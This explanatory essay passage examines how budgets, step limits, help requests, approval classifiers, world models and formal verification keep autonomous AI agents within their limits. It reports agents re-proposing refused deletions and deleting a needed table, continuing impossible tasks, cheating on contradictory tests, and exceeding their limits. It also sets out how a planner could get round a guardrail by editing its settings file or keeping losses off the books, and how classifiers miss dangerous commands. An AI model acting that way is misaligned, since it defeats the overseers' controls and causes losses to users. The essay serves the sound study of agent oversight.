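| Destructive change | Delete a table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above a fixed cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
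| Outside commitment | Email a customer | Pause and hand it to a person |

Actions in the first three classes use none of the budget. For the others, the program estimates how much more the action could lose than its safe default, adds a safety margin and reserves the total from the budget. The margins should keep actual losses within the reserved amount throughout the run, with a probability that the designer chooses. The program doesn't return the reserve even if the action proves harmless, so an agent that makes no mistakes still uses up its authority.

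Chen then plots the share of the proposed authority that the program releases at each budget. In most settings, riskier actions count for more of this authority. In an airline setting with a budget of 500, for example, the program allowed 12 of the 48 actions that carried a charge, but these made up only 4% of the proposed authority.

The curves come from four settings. One is a simulation of five refund cases, and another replays 360 sequences of proposals by three models working on a database. The other two replay published records of a GPT-4o agent serving retail and airline customers. These are the budgets needed to release half, three quarters and 90% of the authority:

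| Setting | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Retail | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Database | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

The database needed 22 times as much as the refunds to release half of the authority. Chen also writes that the database never reached 50% within the tested budgets, but reports a highest released share of 55%, which is consistent with the 6,457.

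In the refund simulation, a fixed cap on each action released 75% of the authority, with an average loss of $287. Chen's method released 77% with a budget of 700 and lost only $147, in a simulation that also charged for refusing legitimate requests. In the database, however, raising the budget from 6,250 to 6,500 increased the average loss from $227 to $947, because the larger budget allowed the agents to delete a table.

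Chen also tested three models live on a real Postgres database, with five runs for each combination of model, task and budget. In one task, the agent had to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed. In the other, it had to clean up rows marked as stale. With a budget of 500, the program prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs. This was almost certain in advance, since the charge for deleting the table was about 6,400. The models' behaviour was more informative:

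| Model | Further proposals after a refusal: table | Further proposals after a refusal: rows | Escalations per run: table | Deleted the table with a budget of 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 5 of 5 runs |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2 of 5 runs |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5 of 5 runs |

The escalations come from a version of the program that sends refused destructive actions to a person. The task with the stale rows produced none, because the safe default for a reversible change is to record it without requiring approval. The number of escalations therefore depends on how the designer classifies actions as well as on the agent.

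Chen, the framework's only author, chose the loss values, the weights and the safe defaults. The 22-fold spread depends on those choices, and a higher price for deleting a table would have widened it. Chen points out that the settings with the least reversible actions needed the most capital, but this isn't an independent finding because the prices were meant to reflect irreversibility. The replayed records also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. Still, the work shows how a company could draw such a curve from its own losses, and how refusals can fail if the classes have gaps. An early version let ten $50 coupons through for free, although it would have refused a single $500 refund. Chen closed this gap by adding up payments to the same customer.

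### How long an agent may run

A designer can also let the agent act alone for a limited number of steps. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, derives a limit from the ways a run can end. At each attempt, the agent may complete the task, stop safely, or cause an effect its operator has not permitted, which Bouke calls an escape. A monitor may also halt the run. Otherwise, the run continues.

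The hazard of each ending is its probability at the next attempt, given that the run hasn't ended yet. Let e be the hazard of an escape and h the total hazard of all endings, including escapes. If both are constant, the run reaches attempt t with probability (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹ and escapes there with probability e. Adding this up over K attempts gives

P(escape within K attempts) = (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)ᴷ).

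To keep this at or below a tolerance ε, K must be no larger than

ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h),

rounded down. If ε is at least e/h, no limit is necessary, because even an unlimited run stays within the tolerance.

With e = 0.001, h = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5, so the agent may make 13 attempts. The risk is then 0.97%, and a 14th attempt would raise it to 1.02%. The agent loses a lot of independence under this limit, because about 51% of runs would still be unfinished after 13 attempts and a person would have to review each one. If the person let them all continue, the overall risk would rise towards 2%.

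Better protection can restore some of this independence. Bouke splits the escape hazard into the probability that the agent attempts something outside its limits and the probability that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. If stricter permissions blocked half of the attempts that now succeed, e would fall to 0.0005 and h to 0.0495. The limit would rise from 13 attempts to 90.

An impossible task has the opposite effect. Suppose completing the task accounted for 0.04 of the original total hazard. If the task can't be completed, h falls to 0.01. The limit falls only to ten attempts, but without a limit the agent would now escape in 10% of runs instead of 2%. Bouke examined 22 reports of real incidents and safety tests in which agents exceeded their limits or tried to. In six, the agent couldn't complete the task within its limits, and in 13, it reportedly continued instead of stopping.

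An attempt in the formula may be a tool call, a model's turn or a minute of running time, but the limit applies only to the unit used to measure the hazards. A wrong purchase that the agent had permission to make doesn't count as an escape. A designer could include it by defining e as the hazard of any harmful event, but would have to measure that hazard separately.

The limit also fails if the hazards change with the budget. Suppose a designer measures them in long runs and then gives the agent 13 attempts. If information about this limit leads the agent to take more shortcuts, e might double to 0.002. Even with h unchanged, the risk within 13 attempts would be about 1.9%, nearly twice the tolerance. The hazards may also rise during a run as the agent runs out of legitimate options. The designer therefore has to measure the hazards under the budget the agent will have.

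Such measurements need a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a constant hazard is below 0.001, an agent would need about 3,000 attempts without a harmful event. Bouke also examined 102 published evaluations of agents and found that none recorded everything needed to estimate all the hazards. Ninety didn't state whether the agent knew its budget. The 13 attempts therefore illustrate the method and aren't a recommendation for any real agent.

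### Deciding when to ask

A limit on run length interrupts the agent regardless of what it is doing. An agent can use a person's time better if it asks for help only when it is uncertain. LLMs can express high confidence in wrong answers, so a designer first has to find out how far to trust that confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, an influential method for doing so.

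Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. An LLM writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The LLM then assigns a confidence to each option. If exactly one option's confidence is above a threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

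Ren and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. In the simplest version, they would take 400 such cases and rank the LLM's confidence in the correct option from highest to lowest. To include the correct option at least 85% of the time, they would use the 341st value as the threshold. A new case from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so its correct option has at least a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of reaching the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the LLM gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, both reach the threshold and the robot asks. If the LLM gives them 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl does, so the robot acts.

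For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues rank whole sequences by the LLM's lowest confidence in any correct step. The guarantee then covers the whole task, even though earlier actions affect later choices. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the comparison methods.

The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration cases and the person always answers correctly. It also gives every mistake the same weight. A designer could instead have the agent ask whenever the expected loss from a mistake exceeds what the user would pay to avoid an interruption. If there is a 5% chance that the booking agent has misread the date, the expected loss is $3 for flight A, which costs $60 to cancel, and $19 for the non-refundable flight B. For a traveller who would pay $5 to avoid an interruption, the agent would ask only about flight B.

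More recent tests show that many LLM agents still can't recognise for themselves when they should stop. Bouke reports that nine models wrongly continued on 23.5% to 73.9% of the 1,036 impossible tasks in FeasiGen, a 2026 test that makes tasks impossible by removing a required tool. In HopRefusalBench, another 2026 test in which agents research questions in several steps, the best of ten models stopped correctly only 42.9% of the time. Further searching also led the models to abandon 20.4% to 67.3% of their initially correct refusals.

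Letting the agent flag a task for a person can greatly reduce cheating. In ImpossibleBench, which uses programming tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of tasks, but on 9% when it had this option. The option only helps if it works. Bouke describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort a task with a command, failed because of a configuration error, and tried to give up seven more times.

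### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers both Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and other companies' agents that use its models. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

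Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

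The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were for approval before an action. These figures don't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

Across other companies' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls, and 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. If those agents asked only before irreversible actions, they would make about one request per 125 calls. But Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. Anthropic also couldn't reliably separate real work from tests.

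### Whether people read the requests

Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. To check for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

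The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, an AI model that judges each command automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where their own code wasn't at risk, and people may take more care with their own systems. Anthropic also published the study to support making the classifier the default.

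Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have chosen different ones for different kinds of work.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

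Since 14 August 2026, the classifier has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. When it blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval, or ends the run if no person is available. These limits restrict repeated attempts at forbidden actions, but not a run's length or cost. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

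### What is worth asking

The experiment with the testers supports the argument that frequent requests make people careless. But the testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Asking less often would not by itself make people good at recognising dangerous commands. Where a designer can state a limit exactly, a program should enforce it, and routine approval shouldn't let the agent exceed it.

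A classifier can also reduce the number of approval requests. Suppose one in 1,000 actions is dangerous. A person who reviews every action would have to find it among 1,000 requests. If the agent asked only about actions the classifier flagged, the person would get about five requests at Anthropic's error rates, and roughly one in six would concern a dangerous action. The person could give each request much more attention. However, the classifier would miss about 17% of the dangerous actions, so the person would never see them.

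Asking is most useful when only the user has the answer. A classifier can detect that a command deletes a branch of a project, but it may not be able to determine whether the user meant "clean up the old branches" to include that one. Asking about a plan may also be more useful than asking about a single command, because people seem to think harder about plans. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions, although some of the rejections must have been matters of taste. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

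The booking agent can therefore leave the price and exposure limits to the budget program and ask the traveller whether a late arrival is acceptable. It should ask before booking the flight, while the hotel is still fully refundable.

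## What must the world model get right?

If the traveller rejects the late flight, the booking agent can cancel the hotel at no cost only if the hotel gives the refund the agent expects. The world model must predict that refund correctly, but it can be wrong about the breakfast or the view without affecting any limit. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment. How much it must capture depends on which mechanism relies on it.

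### What each mechanism needs

| Mechanism | What it needs | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on tool calls | A count of past calls, and no predictions | Nothing, if every call passes through the counter |
| Spending cap | The price of the next payment | Let the agent overspend by the difference |
| Exposure cap | An upper bound on the loss that remains after every attempt to undo an action | Let losses grow while the account still shows money available |
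| Subgoal check | Contracts that describe the tools correctly, and a reliable reading of the state | Accept a wrong result or reject a right one |
| Replanning | Predictions for every step of the horizon, and a terminal safe set that really is safe | Lead the agent into a state with no acceptable plan |

A designer can sometimes remove the need for a prediction. If the booking agent pays with a prepaid card that holds $1,000, it can't overspend even if it misreads every price, because the card will decline any charge above the remaining balance.

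Real exposure can exceed the cap if the upper bound on exposure is too low, as happened in the simulated purchasing fleet. An upper bound that is too high is safe, though it may make the agent miss a good booking.

A subgoal check relies less on prediction than replanning does because it examines what has already happened. It still needs accurate evidence. If a hotel's website returns "confirmed" before it has saved the booking, a check that reads only this reply will pass. The contract may also state the wrong condition, and accurate information about the state won't correct that error.

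A small world model can be enough to guarantee that a system reacts in time. *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) describes CIRCA, an early planning system that controls a simulated robot arm packing parts from a conveyor belt. The arm fails if a part falls off the end of the belt, or if it doesn't press a button soon enough after an emergency light comes on. To guarantee that the arm reacts in time, CIRCA needs a list of the tasks, the longest time each could take, the deadlines and the available resources. For a rectangular part, testing the conditions takes at most 0.2 seconds and placing the part at most 2.5 seconds, and the arm has to be ready to do this at least every 11.2 seconds. Guaranteeing this one reaction therefore means reserving about 24% of the arm's time.

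CIRCA's planner runs separately, so CIRCA doesn't need to predict how long it will take to work out how to pack a new shape. In the meantime, the arm stacks the unfamiliar parts on a table. If there isn't enough time to guarantee every reaction, CIRCA leaves the less important ones unguaranteed. The guarantees rely on the model's worst-case figures, so they no longer apply if parts arrive faster than the model allows.

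### How small errors add up

Replanning requires the most accurate world model because prediction errors accumulate over the horizon. The total variation distance between two sets of predictions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For example, if a payment can only succeed or time out, and the world model gives a 3% chance of a timeout when the true chance is 4%, the distance is one percentage point.

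Suppose the model's prediction for each step is within a distance ε of the truth in every state the plan may reach. Imagine running the plan once in the model and once in the real world. We can pair the random outcomes of the two runs so that, if the runs have agreed so far, they also agree on the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability that they differ at some point in the first H steps is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which is never more than Hε. So for any event during those steps, such as breaking a limit, the model's probability is within Hε of the true one.

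With an error of 1% per step and 20 steps, the exact expression gives 18.2 percentage points and the simpler one gives 20. A plan that seems to have a 1% chance of breaking a limit could really have a chance of about 19%. The simpler formula gives these limits on the hidden risk:

| Error per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 points | 20 points | 100 points |
| 0.1% | 0.5 points | 2 points | 10 points |
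| 0.01% | 0.05 points | 0.2 points | 1 point |

To keep the hidden risk below one percentage point over 20 steps, the error per step can be at most 0.05%. Confirming this with 95% confidence for just one kind of action would take about 6,000 trials without a surprise.

These figures are worst cases. Errors in different steps may offset each other, and many have nothing to do with the limits. But a designer who knows only ε can't rule out the worst case. Replanning after every step stops an old error about the present state from carrying over into the next plan, but each new plan still depends on predictions for its whole horizon.

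The same reasoning bounds the error in a plan's predicted value. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and R, and that the model has the right reward for every state and action. By step t, the agent has been through t − 1 uncertain transitions, so the expected reward at that step is off by at most (t − 1)εR. Adding this up over H steps gives

|predicted value − true value| ≤ εR × H(H − 1)/2.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. With ε = 0.01 and H = 20, the predicted value is off by at most 1.9R, out of a possible total of 20R. With 40 steps, the bound is 7.8R, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it. The plan with the highest predicted value can be worse than the actual best plan by up to twice the bound, because the prediction may be too high for one and too low for the other.

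### How far ahead to plan with a wrong model

A longer horizon makes an agent less short-sighted but adds more prediction error. Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023), in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*, examined this trade-off for a controller that minimises

the predicted cost of the next N steps + an estimate of all later costs.

The terminal value is the planner's estimate of costs beyond its planning horizon. If the model is exact, a longer horizon reduces the effect of an error in the terminal value. If the terminal value is also exact, planning one step ahead is enough. When both contain errors, each extra step reduces the effect of the terminal value's error but increases the effect of the model's error.

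Their upper bound on the extra cost suggests that the best planning horizon is often either one step or as long as possible. One step is better when the terminal value is accurate relative to the model, and a long horizon is better when the model is accurate relative to the terminal value. A booking agent with reliable records of what the rest of a trip costs after each kind of flight could compare flights by adding the average recorded cost to each fare. If it had no such records but could see every price, it should plan the whole trip.

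The planning horizon need not be very long. If a system is controllable, meaning a controller can steer it to any state, a horizon somewhat longer than the number of steps needed to do so can already be nearly as good as an infinite one. Shi and colleagues also studied a controller that improves its model as it runs. With a fixed horizon, their bound on the accumulated extra cost includes a part that grows in proportion to running time. If the horizon instead grows with the logarithm of time, the bound grows only at about the square root of time.

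The analysis covers linear systems with quadratic costs and no limits on states or actions. Shi and colleagues describe their bound as a guide to general behaviour rather than a practical estimate of the error. The analysis therefore doesn't show which horizon is safest. The horizon with the lowest expected cost may be too short for a plan to reach the terminal safe set.

### Why a planner tends to find the model's mistakes

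The world model's average error understates the problem because a planner picks the plan with the best forecast, not a random one. A plan can have the best forecast because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose that several bookings would all really cost $950, and that the forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $30. Each forecast is right on average, but the lowest one isn't:

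| Bookings compared | Average lowest forecast | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $950 | $0 |
| 3 | $925 | $25 |
| 10 | $904 | $46 |
| 100 | $875 | $75 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The usual correction is to move each forecast towards the average before comparing it with a limit. Suppose the true costs of bookings average $950 with a standard deviation of $40, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of $30. The agent should then keep 40²/(40² + 30²), or 64%, of any difference between a forecast and the average, so a forecast of $850 becomes an expected cost of $886. This works only if the designer has good estimates of both standard deviations.

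The effect is more serious when dangerous plans also use fewer resources. Suppose that the world model wrongly rates 5% of dangerous plans as safe, that these errors are independent, and that every dangerous plan is a shortcut that uses fewer resources than any safe plan. If the planner considers ten shortcuts, the chance that the model rates at least one as safe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it does, the planner will choose a dangerous plan. With 100 shortcuts, the chance is over 99%, so a more thorough search is more likely to find a mistake, even with the same world model.

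A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. It must also play no part in the search, because a planner that can keep submitting new plans until one passes is in effect searching for mistakes in both models.

### Planning with a margin for error

The safest way to handle prediction errors is to plan for the worst one that could occur. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Farokhi, Leong and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that learns a linear model of a system while running it. A safety filter corrects each proposed action, using limits tighter than the real ones. If the filter finds a permitted action, the next state is within the real limits with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ.

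The margin has two parts. One covers errors in the learned model and shrinks as more data is collected. The other covers random disturbances and is proportional to 1/√δ, where δ is the permitted chance of a violation, so reducing δ from 5% to 0.05% makes this part ten times as wide. If the system is close to a limit, a wide margin may leave no permitted action.

The designer must supply upper bounds on the disturbances, the model's parameters, and the sizes of the permitted states and actions. The first part of the margin also disappears only if the system moves in enough different ways to reveal how it responds. A booking agent has the same problem with refunds, because it can't learn how reliable they are without cancelling something. The guarantee covers only the next step. Farokhi and colleagues also describe a version that plans several steps ahead, but it tightens only the first step's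 limit.

A designer without such bounds can estimate the margin from past errors using conformal prediction, the same method that sets the threshold for the robots that ask for help. For example, the designer could record the largest prediction error over the horizon in each of 200 past runs, rank these errors from smallest to largest, and use the 191st as the margin around every prediction. A new run from the same source then has at least a 191/201 chance, or just over 95%, of staying within the margin throughout. This guarantee holds for any distribution of errors and any model.

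The calibration assumes that the new run resembles the old ones, and planning can break this assumption. If the past runs came from a cautious planner and the new planner searches for bargains, it will choose kinds of plans that the 200 runs hardly cover. The designer should therefore collect the runs with the planner that the agent will use, and repeat the calibration whenever that planner changes. Even then, the 95% is an average over runs, so the margin might hold in 99% of ordinary trips but only 60% of trips during an airline strike.

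Shortening the planning horizon doesn't require an estimate of the model's error, and by the bound above it reduces the amount of risk that errors can hide. It assumes that something reliable takes over where the plan ends, such as a good terminal value or a terminal safe set. If the agent wrongly believes that a hotel is refundable, a plan that ends by cancelling the room is unsafe however short it is.

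### Language models as world models

No one can write equations for the behaviour of the whole web, so some designers use an LLM to predict what a website or tool will do. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an LLM describe the probable result of each action a web agent was considering, and the agent compared these descriptions before acting. In a test environment, it did about as well as an agent that tried the actions on the sites themselves, and it was four to five times more efficient. Predicting an action's result is also safer than trying the action, because an agent can't always undo a click on "buy".

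The evidence for longer simulations is weaker, since simulating the whole plan accounted for only a little of INTENT's success.

Tests like these measure how many tasks an agent completes, so they show whether the predictions are good enough for choosing between ordinary actions. But a safety limit often depends on unusual replies, such as a refused refund or a payment that times out after the airline has issued the ticket. If 2% of payments time out, an LLM that always predicts success is right 98% of the time, but it misses the 18% chance that at least one of ten payments will time out.

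A safety test would measure what share of harmful outcomes the model predicts. By this measure, ReGuard did much worse in the driving test than its success rate suggests.

### What an agent's success reveals about its world model

An agent that succeeds at many long tasks might be expected to have an accurate world model, even if nobody gave it one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this claim. In their setting, a goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. A procedure that examines only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P of any transition between states with an error of at most

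√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The procedure makes the agent choose between goals based on which it is more likely to achieve. For example, to find out how often a certain request succeeds, it has the agent aim for either at most k successes in ten tries or more than k. The agent's first action commits it to one of these goals. If an optimal agent chooses "more than k" when k is 2 or less, and "at most k" when k is 3 or more, the request succeeds about 30% of the time.

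In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem's guarantee is weakest, relative to an event's probability, when the event is rare. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for an event with a probability of 50%. For an event with a probability of 1%, it is at most 0.021, which is twice the probability. An agent could meet the theorem's condition and still behave as if a 1% chance of disaster were zero. Lowering the bound for that event to 0.001 would require an agent that can handle goals with about 22,000 subgoals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a limited horizon need not learn about improbable transitions.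 They also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal without a world model.

The other conditions are restrictive too. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must observe the state fully and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two conditions if δ is below one half. It also shows that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

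The result for partly hidden states is weaker than it may seem, because the goals refer to the real state and the agent may achieve one without any evidence that it has done so. In the proof, the best strategy after the first choice is to act at random, which works because the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for delay.

The theorems in both papers also require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Any irreversible action, such as buying flight B, breaks this condition, so the theorems don't cover the environments where an exposure cap is most useful.

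Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a capable agent's world model so that people can use it to check the agent's plans. This could help where the agent predicts better than its overseers. But the theorem shows only that a world model can be extracted from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. The overseers would also need another source of predictions for rare and irreversible events.

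### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes writing the world model down and proving that the AI system is safe relative to it. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

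For the booking agent, the specification could be that exposure never exceeds $300. The world model would list every reply the airline and hotel could give, including time-outs, and an upper bound on each cancellation fee. The verifier would then prove that no combination of these replies takes exposure above $300.

The world model must cover every possible future effect that matters to the specification. If it can't predict an effect exactly, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. It must also handle uncertainty both when probabilities are known and when they aren't. The proposal also allows a set of world models, so a proof could cover several competing theories of how the world works.

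The argument for this approach is that testing has limits. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Test results also apply only to conditions like those tested. An autonomous car might drive a million miles safely, then become less safe because other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. They compare the situation with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory.

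Critics doubt that an adequate world model is possible. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to the symbols in a model, and that the physical systems involved in the most serious AI threats are too complex to model and measure well enough for strong guarantees. The bridge comparison partly supports this objection, because engineers could calculate how a beam responds to a load, but there is no comparable theory of how people respond to an email.

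The proposal's main requirement is that the world model's list of possible outcomes include the one that actually occurs. The model doesn't have to predict which one that will be. This works well for cancellation fees, which have an obvious maximum, but badly for people. If the model allowed the reader of an email to do anything, a verifier could hardly ever approve sending one. A designer would have to rule out some responses, and the guarantee would then depend on that judgement.

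Another answer is to check the model during use. Current plans for a British research programme based on the proposal include software that compares incoming observations with the world model and reports anomalies. This can reveal a wrong model before much harm occurs, unless the harm is the first sign of the error. The agent also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the same wrong prediction.

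### What happened to the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run this programme, Safeguarded AI, since mid-2024, with £59 million in funding and Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA first planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and transport under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's output against a world model and a specification.

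The programme has since changed course twice. ARIA cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the project and moved the £18 million for this work to its tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

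It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes this to progress that disproved an earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, now the director, adds in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

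Neither change shows that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for better cyber defences. But the new focus moves the work to a domain where the world model is much easier to get right, because a programming language can have an exact definition of what each instruction does. The work also has a precedent in an earlier American programme, where formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

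Proofs about software still rest on assumptions, for example that the hardware works as described. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The thesis lists how much AI can help as an open question, since this depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

The programme is due to end in late 2027. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a call for proposals that offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified software, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that attacks it. A further round opened on 4 September 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, with a deadline of 31 October and decisions by the end of November. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and the attackers will test each verified system. An attack that succeeds despite a valid proof would show which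 assumption was wrong.

### Planning with a trusted simulator

Some physical domains already have a world model that engineers trust. In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used one of Anthropic's Claude models, which interprets images as well as text, to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Claude examined images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and chose a series of waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to JPL. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

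The AI planner didn't need an accurate model of the rover's mechanics, because the engineers' simulator had one. The check was also easier because the engineers had years of data from the same rover, the ground doesn't react to a plan, and a rover can usually stand still safely while people examine its next drive. Two successful drives are too few to estimate a failure rate. The simulator also can't reveal a rock missing from the terrain data, so the rover still needs to detect hazards as it drives.

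For a software agent, the nearest equivalent is a copy of the system it will change. An agent that needs to delete rows from a database can run the command on a copy first, and a program can count the rows that disappear. This replaces an LLM's prediction with a measurement, which is accurate as long as the copy is up to date. The booking agent can't do this because it has no copy of the airline's systems, and prices can change while it is checking. It has to rely on written refund terms, an upper bound on each loss and a second price check just before it pays.

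## Are the limits enough for an agent that would gain by exceeding them?

An accurate world model helps an agent stay within its limits, but it can also help the agent find ways around them. The booking agent would gain from getting around its exposure cap, because the same trip costs $220 less without the cap. Whether it tries depends on whether the cap is part of its goal or an obstacle to it.

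### Safety by construction

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and now executive chairman of the startup AMI Labs, wants to make the limits part of the agent's planning. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an agent with six modules, including a world model and a module that calculates costs. The agent searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

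LeCun's lecture slides from April 2026 show a more explicit version (LeCun 2026, in *World Models*). The planner proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the resulting states. A task objective scores the outcome, and guardrail objectives score the predicted states for safety. For a long task, each level of the planner generates subgoals for the level below, with guardrails at each level. This is essentially model-predictive replanning. LeCun recommends it over reinforcement learning, which he would use only to correct the world model or the cost estimates when a plan produces an unexpected result.

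In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls such systems controllable and safe "by design not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is additional training, which developers use to make LLMs refuse harmful requests. It may fail on requests unlike those in the training data. LeCun's agent would test every plan against its guardrails before acting, however unusual the request.

The argument is right that a planner has no use for a way around the cap if it rejects every plan that it expects to take exposure above $300, because any plan that used one would fail the test. But this depends on how the designer writes the guardrail. If exposure must stay below the limit stored in a settings file, a plan that first edits the file will pass. If the guardrail uses the total recorded in an account, a plan that keeps a loss out of the account will pass. The guardrail has to refer to a fixed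 number and to the real loss, which the agent can only estimate.

The slides describe guardrails both as costs and as constraints, but a large enough gain on the task could outweigh a cost, while a constraint would still hold. LeCun's world models also predict in an abstract form that leaves out irrelevant and unpredictable details. A guardrail that uses these predictions can't respond to anything they omit, so what it can protect depends on which details the model is trained to leave out.

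### Where the costs come from

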